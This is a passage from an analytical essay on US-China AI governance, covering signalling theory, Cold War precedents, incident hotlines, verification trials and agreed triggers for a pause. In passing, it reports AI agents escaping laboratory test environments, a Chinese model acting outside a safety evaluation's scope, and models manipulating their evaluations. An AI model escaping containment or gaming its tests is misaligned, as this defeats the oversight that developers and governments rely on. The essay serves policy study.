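| Treaty on autonomous weapons, talks since 2014 | Mainly Russia, the United States, Israel and India | The weapons are useful, existing law is enough, or a treaty is premature; an American advisory commission also said nobody could verify a ban | Mostly unwillingness, with some American distrust |
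| US-China talks in Geneva, 2024 | Both | The United States would not negotiate over export controls; China wanted a broader agenda | Neither; a dispute over the agenda, with relative gains behind it |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | The United States | Leave out most private companies | Unwillingness |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | The United States and Britain | "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry; Britain found the text unclear and weak on national security | Unwillingness for the United States; neither for Britain |
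| UN scientific panel, 2026 | The United States and Paraguay | Washington said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate | Unwillingness |
| Military AI principles, A Coruña, 2026 | The United States and China, among others | Delegates mentioned US-European tension; the Dutch minister mentioned fear of one-sided restraint | Unclear |
| Rules for the US-China incident channel, 2026 | Both have yet to publish any | None | Distrust or slow staff work |
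| Slowdown proposed by American executives, 2026 | The United States and China | Trump wants to stay ahead; China calls the warnings fearmongering | Unwillingness and relative gains |

The United States refused both the UN panel and the Paris statement. Distrust explains these refusals least well, because neither the panel nor the statement gave other governments much to cheat on.

The incident channel is the strongest evidence against the claim that governments simply do not want commitments, because Washington itself proposed sharing incident reports and Beijing accepted a weaker version. Washington therefore seems to object more to UN authority than to disclosure. Neither distrust nor unwillingness explains some of the problems. Paul Triolo, an adviser at the consulting firm DGA, told Forlini that the two countries had not yet agreed on basic matters such as the role of government and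 how to test models.

In February 2026 Kratsios was still criticizing a focus on "speculative risks," but by September the American government was proposing incident notifications. Inspection technology had not improved much in those months, while AI agents had escaped from a leading American laboratory's test environment. Greater concern about the danger could explain the change, although the presidents' trade meetings also gave officials a reason to announce something.

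### Pretexts and races that begin in fear

As in the autonomous weapons talks, the reasons governments give for refusing AI limits may be pretexts. A government that fears cheating may hide it, because admitting the fear can expose a weakness in its intelligence. A government that wants no limit can demand impossible inspections. The other side can expose such a pretext by agreeing to the demand. Washington retreated from its demand for unlimited missile inspections when Moscow became willing to accept intrusive ones. Nobody has yet tested governments' objections to AI limits in this way.

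A wish to race can also come from distrust. Ortutay and Sanders write that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he is concerned that China will gain an advantage. China might gain no advantage if it slowed down equally, so the concern could be that it would cheat. Trump's remarks about winning suggest that he also wants to preserve the lead for its own sake. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, because a frightened government and an ambitious one both build data centers and reject limits. Fear can also create a financial interest in racing, because once companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, a limit costs them more, even if the original fear fades.

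The table is biased toward undemanding accords. Officials rarely propose limits that they think nobody could check, so most of the accords that reached a vote or a signing ceremony asked for little. Distrust may have kept more demanding ideas out of negotiations altogether. The response to a formal offer of equal training limits, with inspections in both countries, would separate distrust from unwillingness better than any of these refusals. A government that feared cheating would ask for more access or better equipment, while one that did not want a limit would still refuse after getting both.

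## Steps that need little trust

A formal offer of equal limits with inspections would be a bold first move between governments that suspect each other. Many proposals start with smaller steps that would do a government little harm if its rival took advantage of them. Supporters hope each step will make the next promise easier to believe, but that depends on how much taking the step would harm a government that planned to cheat.

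### What makes a concession convincing

Any government can promise to behave well, so a rival learns more from an act that a dishonest government would avoid. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. In Kydd's theory, two trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 3 units if its rival comes to trust it. An honest government loses 1 unit by making a concession, but a dishonest one would lose 4 because it needs what it would be giving up. Only the honest government makes the concession, so the rival can believe that a government that makes it is honest. If both kinds of government would lose only 1 unit, both would make the concession and the rival would learn nothing from it, and if both would lose 4, neither would make it.

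Real signals are rarely so clear. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington is honest, meaning that it would rather keep a limit than exploit it. If an honest government would make a certain concession 80 percent of the time and a dishonest one 20 percent, seeing Washington make it should raise Beijing's estimate to about 73 percent. If a dishonest government would make it 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 47 percent.

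A rival learns almost nothing from a declaration that humans should control AI, because a government planning a secret race would sign it too. A government would send a clearer signal by letting foreign inspectors confirm that its largest data center did nothing but run finished models for 90 days. If the data center had 100,000 chips running at the speeds assumed earlier, the government would give up about 3 × 10^26 training operations. That loss would hurt a government trying to win a race more than one that wanted a limit, and the data center's owner could still sell access to its models. The signal would be weaker if the rival suspected that the country had plenty of chips elsewhere.

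*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model. The results strongly supported the model's predictions about whether signals raise or lower cooperation, but the players had far less to lose than governments do. Governments also send signals while bargaining over other things. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes signaling for reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from signaling in coercive bargaining. When Washington relaxed its controls on H200 chips during a trade dispute, Beijing could have taken this as reassurance, a bargaining move or a favor to Nvidia.

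### Osgood's plan and the summer of 1963

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had a plan for starting this process without negotiations. He told a disarmament group at Harvard that great powers already respond to each other's military moves and might respond to conciliatory ones in the same way (The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). He set out the plan in a 1962 book and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

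Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government announces each concession before making it, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It varies the kind of concession, so a scientific exchange might follow a military step. It takes bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates, but keeps making concessions for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing at first. With AI, Washington might publish a full account of one laboratory accident and invite Beijing to do the same. It might then open a data center to visitors for a day.

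In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in August. By autumn the exchange was slowing. West Germany and other allies objected, an American election was approaching, and Moscow had begun offering its own initiatives, which Washington felt obliged to match.

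It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center writes that Kennedy knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he himself had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s. The concessions also did not limit either side's future options, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, so a government with bad intentions could have made most of them. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and they might have reached the treaty without Kennedy's announcement.

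### Reporting accidents, and calls that nobody answers

Notifying a rival of AI accidents costs little money, but it reveals weaknesses. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the research group IAPS propose voluntary notices limited to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. Officials would not use the channel to assign blame or exchange intelligence. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are still underdeveloped, which limits the channel because a government cannot pass on warnings that its own companies have not given it.

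A more basic problem is that the other side may not answer the phone. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined the call and later said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere." Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes several earlier failures. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the phone rang unanswered, according to a former Pentagon adviser, and officials did not talk until about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the military link, said Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but referred anything sensitive to their leaders and did not call back.

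The hotline's problems came from politics and procedure, not equipment. Under the 2008 agreement on the military link, when one capital requests a call, the other has at least 48 hours to respond. China's political system makes such decisions slowly and collectively, so its generals cannot improvise. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to escape the consequences of a provocation. A better line will not make a government answer faster if it sees silence as a way to show displeasure.

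Washington and Moscow had more success with their hotline, which they used dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In 1983 an American defense secretary called it "invaluable in major crises." When calls go unanswered, other diplomatic contacts can still help. Karson and Koh note that China did not answer American calls after a fighter collided with a US reconnaissance plane in 2001. Diplomacy still ended the standoff in eleven days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The balloon drama was a drill*. Eleven days would be too long if an AI agent were spreading through a power company's network.

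Karson and Koh propose keeping the AI channel separate from the armed forces, whose contacts are often the first to suffer in a political quarrel, and having technical staff use it for routine exchanges between emergencies. They think the channel is best protected when both governments feel about equally at risk, so that neither can demand concessions for taking part. The two governments may now be closer to that position. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the summer's escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models, as well as a case in which Kimi-K3, a model from China's Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

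### What AI developers asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says companies may be close to automating AI research, which could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

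An early version of the open letter listed 1,171 names, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. The number later passed 1,300, according to IFP, an American think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the effort in statements that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to a count in the same post.

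The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed. Nate Soares of MIRI criticized it for "softpedaling" the danger. The limited request has an advantage for distrustful governments, since Washington could pay for research on monitoring without giving up any of its lead. For the same reason, Beijing would learn little about American intentions from the research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among developers that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

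### Testing models and inspection tools together

Governments could begin by agreeing on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Each side would reveal what it worries about and some of its methods for drawing out abilities a model does not normally show, but neither would have to share its results. The work would mainly take up scarce specialists' time. The tests could fail if developers got hold of the questions and trained their models to pass, and people might learn something dangerous from a detailed test on biological weapons. Participants in the meetings that Tanner and colleagues describe showed some support for going further, generally agreeing that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

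Joint research on verification tools would address a bigger obstacle. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the necessary skills together. For instance, the two countries could set up a small data center with older chips, where one team hides a forbidden training run and another tries to find it.

Such trials could measure the detection rates that a treaty would depend on. If inspectors found all of 11 hidden runs, they could be about 95 percent confident of catching at least 75 percent of similar cheating. But either team might save its best methods for a real violation. The trials would also reveal the tools' weaknesses to both sides. Export controls could prevent engineers from sharing some of the equipment.

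The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it at first, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to help measure an American explosion, and a month later American scientists did the same at a Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

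### Conversations outside government

Scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. In 1986, while the Reagan administration was resisting a ban on nuclear tests, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place American seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The agreement showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitoring equipment on its territory.

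AI researchers have held similar meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, endorsed red lines against AI systems that help build weapons of mass destruction or that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their statement bound neither government.

These meetings cost little, and participants choose what they reveal, so American officials worry about spies. A guest could find out who works on what, or recruit a source. Organizers can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by discussing only published research and agreeing on the guest list in advance. They should not exclude everyone who reports to a government, because a dialogue influences policy only if somebody carries its ideas back to officials. The meetings also fail if the participants have no influence at home.

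### Similar rules at home

Each government could regulate its own developers without signing an international agreement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests requiring independent audits before release and, once a model passes an early-warning threshold, expert approval before further training. Countries would then recognize each other's safety systems where they were equivalent. China already has regulators assess the security of AI models before release, and its 2025 emergency plan puts AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh. In the United States, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

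Unlike an arms reduction, a domestic law keeps much of its value whatever a rival does, so a government can pass one without much fear of being exploited. Foreigners may still learn about the government's intentions from it. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and loosened controls on emigration, which made Western governments more inclined to trust him in foreign policy. If China required independent approval before a company continued a large training run, Washington would learn more about China's intentions than it does from Chinese rules on what chatbots may say, because a government set on racing ahead in AI would dislike the delay.

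Other governments can read a law, but they may not be able to see how it is enforced. A government could exempt military laboratories, overlook violations by a favored company or repeal the rule when a rival caught up. Strict rules also slow developers down, and companies will cite foreign competition when they ask for relief.

### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Wagman wants governments to agree on warning signs, instead of a permanent speed limit, so that development slows before a dangerous ability arrives. Besides AI's growing share of AI research, these signs could include attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing power, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

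*Coordinated Pausing* proposed an earlier version of this idea for companies, in which developers would pause when tests found dangerous abilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AI laboratories should do so if the abilities were dangerous enough. Applying the idea to governments is harder, because each would have to reveal how quickly its laboratories were advancing, which is among the things a rival most wants to know.

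The agreement requires no sacrifice until a sign appears, but it may then require a large one. Suppose a check finds that AI does 20 percent of a laboratory's research. If that share doubles every four months and governments check every six, the next reading would be about 57 percent. To be sure of acting before the share reached 50 percent, governments would have to set the trigger below 18 percent, when many officials would still consider a pause premature. A laboratory could also keep the official figure low by changing how it divided work between people and machines.

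Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, but wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that governments will comply out of self-interest. In May, Wagman (2026) had called for help from people who have coordinated parties that distrust each other. Wagman gained such experience at the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments fight money laundering. Its standards are not a treaty, but members review one another, and banks become wary of countries on its published lists of weak performers. But it has never listed the United States or China, so its record does not show that the method would work on either.

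### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Small agreements can give governments an excuse not to seek larger ones. The 1963 test ban left underground testing legal, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Chatham House (2026) observes that most AI governance goes no further than transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint. It accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, but argues that the main players want fundamentally different things on frontier AI, and that better summits and clearer principles will not change this.

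Supporters of small steps can point to several cases in which a stronger agreement followed.

| First step | What followed | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy halts atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | A treaty banning them two months later | Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 |
| European states, the United States and Canada promise notice of large military exercises, 1975 | Inspections that the host could not refuse, 1986; limits on tanks and other weapons, 1990 | Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy |
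| American and Soviet scientists measure each other's nuclear tests, 1988 | The 1974 limit on underground tests takes effect, 1990 | Both governments had already signed the limit |
| The United States and China set up crisis links, 1998 and 2008 | No limits on weapons | China often declined to use the links |

The 1975 measures are the closest parallel to an AI incident channel. Governments first promised 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. By 1986 they had tightened that arrangement, instead of inventing a new one, to require 42 days' notice, a threshold of 13,000 troops and compulsory inspections. But this took eleven years, and an AI training threshold would become meaningless in that time if efficiency rose sixfold each year.

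The 1988 experiment worked faster because it resolved a specific doubt about a limit that both governments had already negotiated. Washington and Beijing could start joint trials of AI monitoring now, but they have not signed a limit to which they could apply the results.
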